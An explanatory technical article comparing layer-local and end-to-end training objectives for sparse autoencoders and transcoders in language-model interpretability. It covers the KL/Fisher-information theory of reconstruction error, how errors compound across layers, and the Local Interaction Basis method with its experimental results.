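# Layer-local and end-to-end objectives in interpretability and oversight

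## What local and end-to-end objectives measure

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network arrives at its answers by examining the numbers it computes along the way. There are too many of these numbers to read directly, so researchers often train a second network to rewrite them in a form people can understand. They can train it with a *local objective*, which measures how closely it matches what the original network does at one layer, or an *end-to-end objective*, which measures how well it preserves the original network's final output.

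The choice between local and end-to-end objectives matters because meeting one does not guarantee meeting the other. A network may compute much that never affects its answer, and it may be able to reach the same answer in more than one way. The same choice arises when researchers score a finished tool and in oversight, where people use such tools to check what an AI system is doing.

### From text to a prediction

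A language model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Most language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a transformer as an embedding that turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), a series of blocks that add to that vector, and an unembedding that turns the result into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one, called the model's output distribution.

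Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a layer of simple units called neurons that works on each position separately. Both add their results to a running total:

$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

At any depth, the residual stream is the running total of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have written. It does no processing of its own, and what one layer writes stays there until another layer deletes it. Its vector at one layer for one position is called an activation, as are the inputs and outputs of an MLP. In GPT2-small, a 2019 OpenAI model that much of this literature relies on, this vector has 768 numbers. Some of the information they carry is for the next layer, some is for a much later layer, and some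 may be left over from earlier steps and have no further use.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Individual neurons are awkward units for an explanation because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*). One hypothesis about why, called superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. The directions then overlap, which does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once.

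If that is right, it should be possible to write each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. This is the job of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). For an activation $a$ it computes

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = W_d h + b_d$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of $W_d$ are the directions, and the entries of $h$ say how strongly each one is active. A direction together with its strength is a feature. The usual loss is

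$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1$$

The first term, averaged over many activations, is the mean squared error (MSE). The second penalizes the sum of the feature strengths, so every active feature adds to the loss, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) describes a common alternative, the TopK SAE, which keeps only the $K$ largest entries of $h$ and therefore needs no penalty.

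Features can be quite specific. Cunningham and colleagues found one that is active almost only on apostrophes. Subtracting it from the residual stream mainly lowered the logit for "s" as the next token, as one would expect from a feature that helps the model finish words like "let's".

A transcoder uses the same equations with a different target. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, feed it the input $x$ of an MLP and train it to predict that MLP's output:

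$$\mathcal{L}_{TC} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

Here $z(x)$ holds the transcoder's feature strengths. An SAE describes what is present at one place in the network, while a transcoder approximates a step of computation between two places. The transcoder's standard objective is still local because its loss compares activations at a single layer's output and does not depend on the model's prediction. The language model stays frozen during training. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) trains transcoders with 163,840 features each on up to billions of tokens.

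### Three objectives on one small network

Take a network with three layers, $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$, and attach an SAE after the first:

$$a_1 = f_1(x), \qquad a_2 = f_2(a_1), \qquad y = \text{softmax}(f_3(a_2))$$

Suppose $a_1$ consists of four numbers, $u$, $v$, $w$ and $t$. The number $u$ varies widely from input to input, but layer 2 ignores it and passes $v$, $w$ and $t$ on unchanged. Layer 3 bases its prediction on $v + t$ and ignores $w$. On real text, $t$ is always zero.

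| Objective | What it minimises or ranks | Later layers the signal crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Same-layer | $\lVert a_1-\hat a_1\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$ | none |
| Next-layer | $s(d)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J d\rVert_2^2$ | $f_2$ |
| End-to-end | $\text{KL}(\hat y, y)+\lambda\lVert h\rVert_1$ | $f_2$ and $f_3$ |

The same-layer objective measures only how accurately the SAE reconstructs $a_1$, so layers 2 and 3 do not have to run during training. An SAE with too few features to cover everything will therefore tend to use them on $u$, which varies most but has no effect on the output. The main criticism of standard SAEs in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) is that a feature's effect on MSE may have little to do with its importance for the network's behaviour.

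The next-layer objective scores each direction $d$ by $s(d)$, which measures how far a small push along $d$ moves the next layer's activations, on average over the data. $J$ is the Jacobian of layer 2, the matrix of derivatives $\partial a_2 / \partial a_1$. The score is zero for $u$ and one for $w$, so this objective discards $u$ but keeps $w$, even though layer 3 discards $w$. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) develops this approach into a full method. It starts at the last layer and works backwards, so some information about later layers reaches the earlier ones.

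For the end-to-end objective, the SAE's output $\hat a_1$ takes the place of $a_1$, and the frozen layers 2 and 3 turn it into a new prediction $\hat y$. The loss compares the new prediction with the old one through the KL divergence,

$$\text{KL}(p, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. (It is not symmetric, and papers differ on which distribution they write first.) The gradient travels back through layer 3 and layer 2 to the SAE. Dropping $u$ or $w$ now costs nothing, and the only thing worth a feature is $v$.

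However, the SAE could set $v$ to zero and write its value into $t$ instead. Layer 3 would receive the same sum and the KL divergence would be zero, but the SAE would describe a computation that the original network never performs on real text. Braun and colleagues worried about this possibility, so they also tested a version that penalises errors in the activations of later layers. In the small network this adds the term $\frac{\beta}{2}\lVert a_2 - \hat a_2 \rVert_2^2$, where $\beta$ sets its weight. The term penalises writing $v$'s value into $t$, but it also restores the penalty for dropping $w$, and Braun and colleagues concede that it may bring back less important features.

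An end-to-end loss also depends on the training text. If a direction changes the prediction only on inputs missing from that text, preserving it does not lower the loss. An MSE loss would still preserve the direction if it varied on ordinary inputs, which could matter to someone who wants to monitor what a model represents as well as what it does.

Many tools combine these terms. Karvonen uses KL divergence with same-layer MSE. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses both and adds "bridging" losses. One set of bridging losses takes the activations at some layer of the sparse replacement, runs them through the remaining layers of the original model and compares the predictions. A second set runs the original's activations through the remaining layers of the replacement. The first set would penalize a computation that departs from the original's and works only if the replacement's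 own later layers complete it.

### How researchers score the result

L0 is the average number of features active on a token, and lower means sparser. For a TopK SAE, it is $K$. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that a feature in an ordinary transcoder writes to one layer, while a feature in a cross-layer transcoder writes to many, so the same L0 can stand for quite different amounts of machinery in the two tools.

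The usual measure of fidelity is the increase in cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. Researchers measure cross-entropy on held-out text, replace the activations with their reconstruction, measure it again and subtract. GPT2-small has a cross-entropy of 3.139 on the text that Braun and colleagues used. An increase of 0.145, typical of the SAEs they examined closely, lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token from about 4.3% to about 3.7%.

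Small increases in loss can represent a large drop in ability. In the 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied in 2026, a rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.84 reduced the model's performance to what it had been after about 27% of its training compute.

KL divergence is closely related to cross-entropy increase, but it compares the whole output distribution with the original model's, so it registers any change, including one that improves the prediction.

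Researchers have usually trained SAEs on MSE and then judged them by cross-entropy increase. One could defend this mismatch, since a score that nobody optimised is a more independent test. Braun and colleagues raise this objection to their own approach, citing Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They answer that a good explanation should account for as much of the network's performance as possible, so it makes sense to optimise for that directly. This seems reasonable, but an end-to-end tool then needs some other check, because a low loss can come from a detour like the one through $t$.

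The number of live features measures how much of the dictionary is in use. A feature is dead if it never activates over a long stretch of text. Braun and colleagues use 500,000 tokens, and other groups use other thresholds. At the same fidelity, a dictionary with fewer live features gives a shorter overall description of the network.

Agreement between random seeds asks whether two training runs that differ only in their random starting point find the same features. The usual measure is mean max cosine similarity, which comes from Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, an interim report of December 2022. For dictionaries $D$ and $D'$,

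$$\text{MMCS}(D, D') = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} \max_{d' \in D'} \cos(d, d')$$

The score pairs each feature with its closest match in the other dictionary and averages the similarity of the pairs. The reasoning is that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one, so two runs that agree have probably both found something real.

Bushnaq and colleagues obtained 0.81 for transcoders with a local MSE loss and 0.44 for transcoders with an end-to-end loss. One would expect this gap if many sets of features can produce the same output in different ways. But they are unsure how much weight to give the gap, since a network may have more than one faithful decomposition.

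Seed agreement also calls for caution because it can change a great deal while the objective stays local. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment on GPT-2 in which an extra sparsity penalty raised the share of the 50 most important features that recurred across seeds from 11% to 98%, with hardly any change in reconstruction error. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the conditions under which two runs should match. One is that every best solution to the training problem contains the same features, which we can't assume for a real model.

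When researchers build a system whose true features they know, they can use the same similarity measure to compare a dictionary with those features. On Conjecture's artificial data, SAEs recovered the true features over a wide range of penalties, but when the penalty was too low they reached a low reconstruction error while recovering the features poorly. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests SAEs on MLP outputs that are sparse sums of known vectors. The SAE has exactly as many features as there are vectors, so it could match them perfectly, but its similarity to them was only between 0.37 and 0.47. Transcoders did better on every measure in every configuration, possibly because they have to learn which inputs activate each vector, while an SAE only has to find a sparse code for an output it is given.

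Researchers who compare methods on several measures often claim a *Pareto improvement*, meaning that one method is better than another on at least one measure and worse on none. They usually vary the sparsity penalty, plot cross-entropy increase against L0 for each method, and check whether one curve lies below the other throughout. The claim covers only the measures on the plot. Braun and colleagues claim a Pareto improvement for end-to-end SAEs on cross-entropy increase, L0 and live features, but they also report slower training and, without the later-layer penalty, less agreement between seeds.

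### Two meanings of "local"

So far "local" has meant confined to a layer, but even in this sense usage varies. Braun and colleagues call an SAE local if it is trained only on its own layer. The Local Interaction Basis is local because it uses the next layer, whereas a "global" version uses the final one.

"Local" can also mean valid only near one point, as a tangent is close to a curve only near where they touch. Gradients are local in this sense. Suppose a later feature has strength $z' = \text{ReLU}(z - 1)$, where $z$ is the strength of an earlier feature. On an input where $z = 2$, $z'$ is 1 and the derivative is 1. A common attribution method multiplies the derivative by the activation, which gives the earlier feature a contribution of 2. But ablating the earlier feature (setting $z$ to zero) lowers $z'$ by only 1. Integrated gradients, the method that accompanies the Local Interaction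 Basis, instead averages the derivative over the path from zero to the actual value. Here the average is one half, so the attribution is 1, which matches the effect of ablation.

Dunefsky and colleagues use "local" in a related sense, to describe what an MLP does on a single input. The gradient through an MLP changes from one input to the next, so a link between SAE features on either side of it may hold for one sentence but not another. Transcoders avoid part of this problem because the amount one transcoder feature contributes to a later one is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by a fixed number that depends only on the weights.

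"Local" can mean confined to one layer or accurate only for small changes, and a tool can be local in one sense but not the other. MSE is confined to one layer, but it measures the error exactly, without a linear approximation. The derivative of the final output with respect to an early activation depends on every later layer, but it accurately estimates the effect of small changes only. The next-layer score $s(d)$ is local in both senses. End-to-end training uses gradients to choose each step, but it computes its loss by running the network with the reconstruction in place. Using "local objective" for the layer sense and "local approximation" for estimates from gradients helps keep the two distinct.

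### A short history

In a 2022 report, Conjecture tested SAEs mainly on artificial data. Its results on a small language model looked different enough that it called for further experiments. In 2023, Cunningham and colleagues applied SAEs to Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open language models, and found the features easier to interpret than neurons or principal components. Both groups trained their SAEs on reconstruction error.

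In May 2024, the research organisation Apollo Research published two alternatives. The Local Interaction Basis did well on small test networks but brought no substantial gain on language models. The end-to-end SAEs of Braun and colleagues matched the performance of standard SAEs with fewer than half as many active features. Dunefsky and colleagues followed in June with transcoders, which are still trained with a local loss.

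Comparisons under matched conditions came later. In 2025 Karvonen compared full end-to-end training with a short end-to-end fine-tune on the same amount of data, and found that the fine-tune usually did as well or better. In 2026 Bushnaq and colleagues gave transcoders the same end-to-end loss as their own method, which decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations. They found that the transcoders did well under the conditions they were trained in and badly under others. Local training is still used. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) trains a cross-layer transcoder to minimise squared error summed over the outputs of every MLP layer, with no term for the model's prediction.

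## Theory: when reconstruction error and output error disagree

How much a reconstruction error changes the model's prediction depends on the error's direction as well as its size, so local training is not necessarily a safe shortcut. For small errors, a short calculation shows how direction affects the prediction.

### From reconstruction error to output error

Let $a$ be an activation and $\hat a = a + e$ its reconstruction, so that $e$ is the error. The later layers turn $a$ into logits $g(a)$, and the error shifts these by $\Delta = g(a+e) - g(a)$. Let $p$ be the original output distribution and $\hat p$ the new one. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, $\hat p_i$ is proportional to $p_i \exp(\Delta_i)$. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

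$$\text{KL}(p, \hat p) = \log \sum_i p_i \exp(\Delta_i) - \sum_i p_i \Delta_i$$

which is exact. When the shifts are small, the first-order terms cancel. What remains is half the variance of the shifts across tokens, where each token counts in proportion to its probability:

$$\text{KL}(p, \hat p) \approx \frac12 \Big[ \sum_i p_i \Delta_i^2 - \Big( \sum_i p_i \Delta_i \Big)^2 \Big]$$

An error that raises every logit by the same amount does not change the output probabilities, and a small shift in the logit of a very improbable token barely changes them.

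For a small error, $\Delta \approx Je$, where $J$ is now the Jacobian of all the later layers together, from $a$ to the logits. This turns the variance into a formula in $e$:

$$\text{KL}(p, \hat p) \approx \tfrac12\, e^\top F e, \qquad F = J^\top \big(\text{diag}(p) - p p^\top\big) J$$

The matrix in brackets is the Fisher information of the output distribution, a standard measure of how fast a distribution changes as its parameters move. The Jacobian carries it back to the layer where the error occurred. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula for steering, which adds a vector to an activation to change a model's behaviour. Swapping the two distributions in the KL divergence leaves the quadratic term unchanged, as *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) points out.

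Squared error is $e^\top e$, the same expression with the identity matrix in place of $F$. To compare the two, split $e$ into components $e_i$ along the eigenvectors of $F$, whose eigenvalues are $\lambda_i$:

$$\lVert e \rVert^2 = \sum_i e_i^2, \qquad \text{KL} \approx \frac12 \sum_i \lambda_i e_i^2$$

If all the eigenvalues equal some number $c$, then KL is $c/2$ times the squared error, and minimising one minimises the other. If they differ, an error of length one can produce any KL between half the smallest eigenvalue and half the largest. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) calls this an "objective-metric mismatch". A single rescaling of the activations would not generally remove the mismatch, because $F$ depends on $J$ and $p$, which change from input to input.

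The three objectives in the previous section's small network differ in what they use for $F$. Wang and colleagues show that $F$ at one layer equals $A^\top F_{\text{next}} A$, where $A$ is the Jacobian of that layer alone and $F_{\text{next}}$ is the matrix one layer later. The same-layer objective uses the identity in place of $F$. The next-layer objective uses $A^\top A$, which treats every direction in the next layer as equally important. For small errors, the end-to-end objective uses the whole product. The Local Interaction Basis of Bushnaq and colleagues comes close to this recursion, because it works backwards through the layers, scaling each layer's directions by their importance.

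Cross-entropy increase behaves a little differently from KL, because an error can lower cross-entropy if it happens to favour the token that came next. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*, found that this first-order effect dominated when they perturbed the activations of trained models. The quadratic formula alone predicted the change in cross-entropy poorly, but it predicted KL well for moderate perturbations. If a model's probabilities match the real frequencies of tokens, the first-order effects should average out over a long text, so the two measures should agree better on a whole test set than on a single token.

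### A two-coordinate example

Take a model that answers yes or no, with the activation $(10, 1)$. The logit for "yes" is twice the second coordinate, so it equals 2 and the probability of "yes" is 0.88. Suppose a reconstruction can keep only one coordinate and must set the other to zero.

| Reconstruction | Squared error | KL (nats) | Quadratic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(10, 0)$ | 1 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
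| $(0, 1)$ | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Keeping the first coordinate gives a squared error a hundred times smaller than keeping the second. But it lowers the probability of "yes" to 0.5, so "yes" is no longer the more likely answer. Keeping the second coordinate leaves the prediction unchanged.

For a yes/no output, *Concept frustration* (2026) gives the Fisher matrix as $F = P(1-P)\,vv^\top$, where $P$ is the probability of "yes" and $v$ is the gradient of the logit. Here $v = (0, 2)$, so the only nonzero entry of $F$ is $0.105 \times 4 = 0.42$, and half of that is the 0.21 in the table. That estimate is more than a third too low because the formula uses the value of $P(1-P)$ at the starting point, 0.105, but the value rises to 0.25 as the logit falls to zero. The order of the distributions again matters at this distance, since the reversed KL is 0.43. The formula is close for a smaller error. If the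 reconstruction shrinks the second coordinate by only a tenth, the KL is 0.0022 and the formula gives 0.0021.

This limit matters in practice because interpretability researchers often delete a component outright. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) applies the quadratic formula to small added noise, but measures KL directly when it removes whole directions. Wang and colleagues derive a radius within which the formula is guaranteed to be accurate. The radius is proportional to the smallest eigenvalue of $F$ among the directions considered, so it shrinks as the eigenvalues spread apart. In their synthetic tests, typical steps were 82 to 1,183 times longer than this radius. The steering directions they computed were still almost exactly right, which suggests that the guarantee is far stricter than necessary. Only a test can therefore show whether the formula holds for the errors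 of a real SAE.

A direction with an eigenvalue of zero can also matter. Suppose a later neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(v - 1)$ and $v$ is currently 0.5. The neuron is off and its derivative is zero, so $F$ shows no sensitivity to $v$ through this neuron. But an error that raises $v$ to 2.5 would switch the neuron on.

People also read activations directly, for instance by fitting a linear probe that predicts some property of the text. MSE does not determine which probes will still work on a reconstruction. Deshpande (2026) proves this in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* with two reconstructions of the same two-dimensional data. Each gets one coordinate wrong by 0.5 on one example, so they have the same squared error, and each uses one active feature per example. But a probe for the first coordinate gives correct answers on only one of the reconstructions, and a probe for the second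 coordinate gives correct answers only on the other.

### Errors that pass through several layers

When researchers replace several layers at once, each replacement adds an error of its own, and the layers after it transform that error. Let $r_k$ be the size of the error that replacement $k$ adds. Let $\gamma_k$ be the gain of layer $k$, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch the difference between two inputs. After $L$ layers the total error is at most

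$$\sum_{k=1}^{L} r_k \prod_{s=k+1}^{L} \gamma_s$$

If each of three layers adds an error of size 1 and has a gain of 1.5, the first error passes through two more layers and can grow to 2.25. The second passes through one and can grow to 1.5, and the third stays at 1, so the total can reach 4.75. With a gain of 0.5, the total can reach $0.25 + 0.5 + 1 = 1.75$. The difference grows with depth. Over twelve layers, the depth of GPT2-small, the total can reach about 257 with a gain of 1.5 but stays below 2 with a gain of 0.5.

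Bounds of this kind are common in work on quantization, which stores a network's weights in fewer bits to save memory. *When Bits Break Recourse* (2026) derives one in this way and notes that it covers errors in activations as well as weights, so it should carry over to SAEs and transcoders. But the $r_k$ in the formula is the error a replacement makes on the input it actually receives, which earlier replacements have distorted. A replacement trained locally, using only the original model's activations, was not trained on such inputs, so its error on them may exceed its training loss.

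An error in a transformer's residual stream passes to the next layer unless something removes it. If the error has little effect on what the layers add, the gain is close to 1, and the worst-case total error grows by about one unit per layer.

The bound assumes that all the errors end up pointing the same way. If they point in unrelated directions, and each layer stretches all directions equally, their squares add instead, and the total in the first example is about 2.9 instead of 4.75. Errors can even cancel. Some methods try to correct earlier errors by fitting each layer to reproduce the original layer's output from the distorted input. In *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?*, Guo (2026) proves that this does no harm on average in networks without nonlinearities, provided the new rounding errors average to zero regardless of earlier errors and their typical size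 does not depend on the correction.

Without such conditions, compensation can make the final prediction worse, even if each step is a local improvement. Suppose the inherited error shifts the output by $+1$ and the new error shifts it by $-1$. The two cancel, so the output is correct. If a layer compensates for the inherited error, only the new error remains, and the output is off by $-1$. Guo also shows that compensation can fail in networks with ReLUs even when the rounding errors average to zero.

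SAE errors may be less likely to cancel than rounding errors. The usual sparsity penalty makes SAEs systematically underestimate feature strengths, a problem Braun and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work. If every SAE in a stack weakens the signal in the same way, their errors are more likely to add up than to cancel.

An end-to-end loss accounts for all this automatically, because it measures only the combined effect. But for the same reason, two replacements can each be wrong and still score well if their errors offset each other.

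### What an end-to-end objective leaves open

In the two-coordinate example, the reconstructions $(0, 1)$, $(10, 1)$ and $(-400, 1)$ all have a KL of zero, so the end-to-end loss doesn't distinguish them, even though only $(10, 1)$ describes the activation correctly. The same holds in any network for errors in directions that don't affect the output. A sparsity penalty narrows the choice by favouring solutions that need the fewest or weakest features. In this case it would probably remove the first coordinate, which seems harmless. In general, though, a solution's low sparsity penalty is weak evidence that the original network works that way.

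In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) explain why trained networks should contain many directions that do not matter. They study weights instead of activations, asking which weights can change without changing what the network computes. They define a behavioural loss as the average squared difference between the outputs of the altered and original networks, and suggest KL divergence as an alternative for language models. The loss landscape gives the loss for every setting of the weights, and it is degenerate where the weights can change without raising the loss.

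Their main argument rests on the chain rule. If the weight $W_{ij}$ connects activation $a_j$ to the input $u_i$ of the next layer's unit $i$, then for any output $f$

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial f}{\partial u_i}\, a_j$$

A weight is therefore free to change if the activation it multiplies is always zero on the data, or if the output does not respond to the unit it feeds. Combinations of weights can be free for the same reasons. If a layer's activations always have zero component along some direction, each unit in the next layer has one free combination of incoming weights, so a layer that feeds 1,000 units has 1,000 free directions. If a later layer discards a direction, earlier weights and combinations of weights that affect only that direction are also free, at least for small changes. Groups of ReLU neurons that are active on exactly the same inputs are a third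 source of freedom, because the network can mix their signals and unmix them afterwards.

Bushnaq and colleagues think these free directions obscure the network's real computation, so a good description of the network should leave them out. This supports end-to-end training, which doesn't reward the SAE for representing them. But if a direction can be dropped without affecting the output, the SAE can also write anything into it without increasing the output error.

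We can't always label directions one at a time, either. Bushnaq and colleagues give the loss $w_1^2 w_2^2$ as an example. When both weights are zero, changing either one alone leaves the loss at zero, but changing both raises it. Features could behave similarly. If two features carry the same information and the model needs only one, deleting either leaves the loss unchanged but deleting both raises it a lot, so features that are unimportant individually may not be safe to delete together.

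Braun and colleagues consider two kinds of detour. The first goes through a transformation in a later layer that the network does not normally use, like the detour through $t$ in the previous section. The second goes through a transformation that the network uses for something else. The first kind may be rarer than the example suggests. Most networks are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this pushes weights toward zero if they read from directions that never vary in training. In the small network, $t$ was always zero on real text, so weight decay would tend to remove the connection from $t$ to the output. It would not remove the connections that the second kind of detour relies on, because the network needs them for another purpose.

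Braun and colleagues tested a penalty on later-layer errors, which removes much of this freedom. In a residual network, most of an error at one layer persists at the next, so the penalty applies to almost every direction, including many that don't affect the final prediction. The penalty therefore resembles ordinary MSE, which is probably why it can bring back less important features.

Other objectives have the same weakness when they constrain only some of the properties that matter. Deshpande considers one that measures only whether linear probes, refitted to the reconstruction, would make the same predictions as before. An SAE could satisfy it perfectly while rotating the whole activation space, because the refitted probes would rotate too. But the language model's later layers stay frozen, so they could not process the rotated activations correctly. Deshpande therefore combines the objective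 with MSE, which penalizes the rotation. On GPT2-small, the combination reduced the distortion of probe predictions by about 11% without increasing reconstruction error, but the resulting SAEs did worse on a test of how well the frozen model handles indirect objects.

### Training on the measure used for evaluation

Testing on new text partly answers the Goodhart objection to end-to-end SAEs. It would catch an SAE that had only fitted peculiarities of its training text, which is a danger when the training set is small. In quantization experiments on two 8-billion-parameter models, Guo found that settings chosen to lower the full-network loss on one set of texts did not reliably lower it on others. Braun and colleagues trained on about 400 million tokens, so overfitting is probably a smaller concern for their SAEs. But new text of the same kind would not reveal a detour, because a detour that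 works on the training text will usually work on the new text too.

Braun and colleagues reply that researchers should optimise directly for the performance they want to explain. This is a convincing defence of the target, since MSE is also a proxy, and the formula for $F$ shows why it can be a poor one. The reply is less convincing when applied to the score, because we can't tell from the score whether the SAE reached the target through the same computation as the original network. Reconstruction error at later layers, which Braun and colleagues also report, is a better check on that, as long as it was not part of the training loss.

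Another response is to use information about the output without putting it in the loss. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) keep squared error as the training loss but change how a TopK SAE chooses its active features. Their SAE ranks each feature partly by its strength and partly by a gradient estimate of how much removing it would change the model's loss. They chose this design partly because putting gradients into the loss was unstable and computationally demanding. They also cite a hypothesis that end-to-end SAEs succeed by moving activations outside the range the model normally produces, which would be a case of the detour problem.

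### How uneven real models are

The theory alone doesn't determine how large the disagreement is in practice, which depends in part on how unequal the eigenvalues of $F$ are. For GPT2-small, Wang and colleagues computed $F$ exactly at four layers and found it at least 97% away from the nearest multiple of the identity. This measure is harsh, since even a matrix with half its eigenvalues equal and the other half zero would score 71%. Their effective rank, which estimates how many directions account for most of the sensitivity, is easier to interpret. It was about 18 out of 768 dimensions at layer 3 and 131 at layer 11. Mudarisov and colleagues found a similar pattern in several larger models, where perturbations along sensitive directions changed the output by orders of magnitude more than perturbations of equal length elsewhere. Olmo and colleagues likewise found only a weak link between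 the length of a random perturbation and its effect on the loss.

An uneven $F$ is not enough to make MSE misleading, however. Let $C$ be the average of $ee^\top$ over the data, which describes the directions in which a tool's errors tend to fall. If $F$ were the same for every input, the expected KL for small errors would be

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{KL}] \approx \tfrac12\, \text{tr}(FC)$$

If the errors spread evenly over all directions, this is proportional to the MSE, however uneven $F$ may be, so MSE would rank tools correctly. It ranks them wrongly when one tool's errors fall mostly in sensitive directions and another's fall mostly in harmless ones. There is some theoretical reason to expect this, since an SAE trained on MSE tends to reconstruct low-variance directions poorly, and some of those may matter a great deal to the output. But the theory doesn't predict how often this happens. Zaher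 and colleagues analysed 844 SAEs across every layer of two language models and related their reconstruction error to the shape of the activations, but did not compute $F$. To find out how much a particular SAE's errors matter, researchers have to put its reconstructions into the model and measure what changes.

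## Experiments with objectives that link neighbouring layers

Several groups have tried objectives that fall between reconstruction and end-to-end training and depend on how one layer's features affect the next layer. The Local Interaction Basis keeps the directions that affect the next layer most. Jacobian SAEs are trained to find features with few connections to the features on the other side of an MLP. The objective for transcoders and sparse-to-sparse learning is to predict the output of the network's next step.

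### Computing the Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq and colleagues tried to describe each layer in coordinates that leave out anything later layers don't use and that interact with as few coordinates in the next layer as possible. Their method takes averages over a dataset and solves two eigenvalue problems per layer, so it needs no gradient descent. Unlike an SAE's dictionary, the result has at most as many features as the layer has dimensions, and all of them can be active at once.

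The first step finds the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. If $\bar a$ is the mean activation, these directions are the rows of $U$ and their variances are the diagonal entries of $D$ in

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-\bar a)(a-\bar a)^\top\big] = U^\top D\, U$$

The method drops directions with almost no variance and divides each remaining coordinate by its standard deviation, which gives $\tilde a = D^{-1/2}U(a-\bar a)$. After this rescaling, called whitening, every coordinate has a variance of one, so a direction no longer counts for more just because the activations vary widely along it.

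The second step measures how much each direction affects the next layer. Let $J(x)$ be the Jacobian of the next layer's features with respect to $\tilde a$ on input $x$. Averaging over inputs gives

$$M = \mathbb{E}\big[J^\top J\big] = V^\top \Lambda V$$

The rows of $V$ are the right singular vectors of all the Jacobians stacked into one tall matrix, and $\Lambda$ holds the squared singular values, averaged over the data. If a singular value is zero, small changes along its singular vector never affect the next layer on this dataset, so the method drops that direction. It scales the remaining directions by their singular values. The final features are $\hat a = \Lambda^{1/2}V\tilde a$, and their scale reflects their influence on the next layer instead of their variance.

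Singular vectors should also make the connections between layers sparse, because they split a linear layer into separate channels, each from one input direction to one output direction. In their work on degeneracy, Bushnaq and colleagues prove that the method finds these channels when every layer is linear. They have no proof that its rotation gives the sparsest connections in a nonlinear network, where the Jacobian varies with the input and any single rotation is a compromise.

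The Jacobian $J$ is defined in terms of the next layer's features in their new coordinates, so the method must work backwards from the last layer. At the last layer it uses principal components without whitening. In the small network from the first section, $t$ never varies, so the first step drops it. At layer 2, $w$ doesn't affect the prediction, so the second step drops $w$. At layer 1, neither $u$ nor $w$ affects what is left of layer 2, so the method keeps only $v$. The simple next-layer score $s(d)$ would have kept $w$.

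The last step is to draw a graph of how features interact. Bushnaq and colleagues measure the strength of each edge with integrated gradients, the path-averaging method from the first section, and take the root mean square over the dataset. They treat a layer's bias as an extra input equal to one. Scaling all the inputs of a ReLU layer then scales its output by the same factor, so the derivative is constant along the path and one evaluation is enough. The earlier example of $\text{ReLU}(z-1)$ varied only $z$, but here the constant varies too. With $z=2$, the method now attributes 2 to the feature and $-1$ to the constant. These add up to the correct output, but the feature's share no longer matches the effect of ablating it.

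To test whether the connections are sparse, Bushnaq and colleagues delete edges from weakest to strongest and count how many must remain to preserve the network's performance. They delete an edge by computing one later feature as if one earlier feature were zero, while all the other later features still receive the earlier feature's actual value.

### Results on small networks and on GPT2-small

The first test was modular addition, where a network receives two numbers from 0 to 112 and returns the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. Small transformers usually solve this with sines and cosines of a few frequencies, so researchers know roughly which features to expect. Bushnaq and colleagues trained five one-layer transformers from different random seeds, and all five reached 100% accuracy.

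They looked for features that receive connections from the previous layer but send none to the next, which suggests that the network computes them but never uses them. Among the first 25 features of the middle layer, they counted about 14 of these across the five seeds with principal components and 3 with the new basis. They counted by eye from plots and expected some false positives. Principal components included many more irrelevant features in the layer just before the output, but that failure is less interesting because the next step is a linear projection, and one could compute the principal components after it.

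The new basis's features were no clearer than principal components. Bushnaq and colleagues counted how many of the top ten features in each layer consisted almost entirely of one frequency. Across five seeds, the totals were 74 for the new basis and 68 for principal components, but one seed accounts for the difference. Without it, the totals were 61 and 63. The new basis needed fewer edges across the attention layer in all five seeds, but across the MLP in only three.

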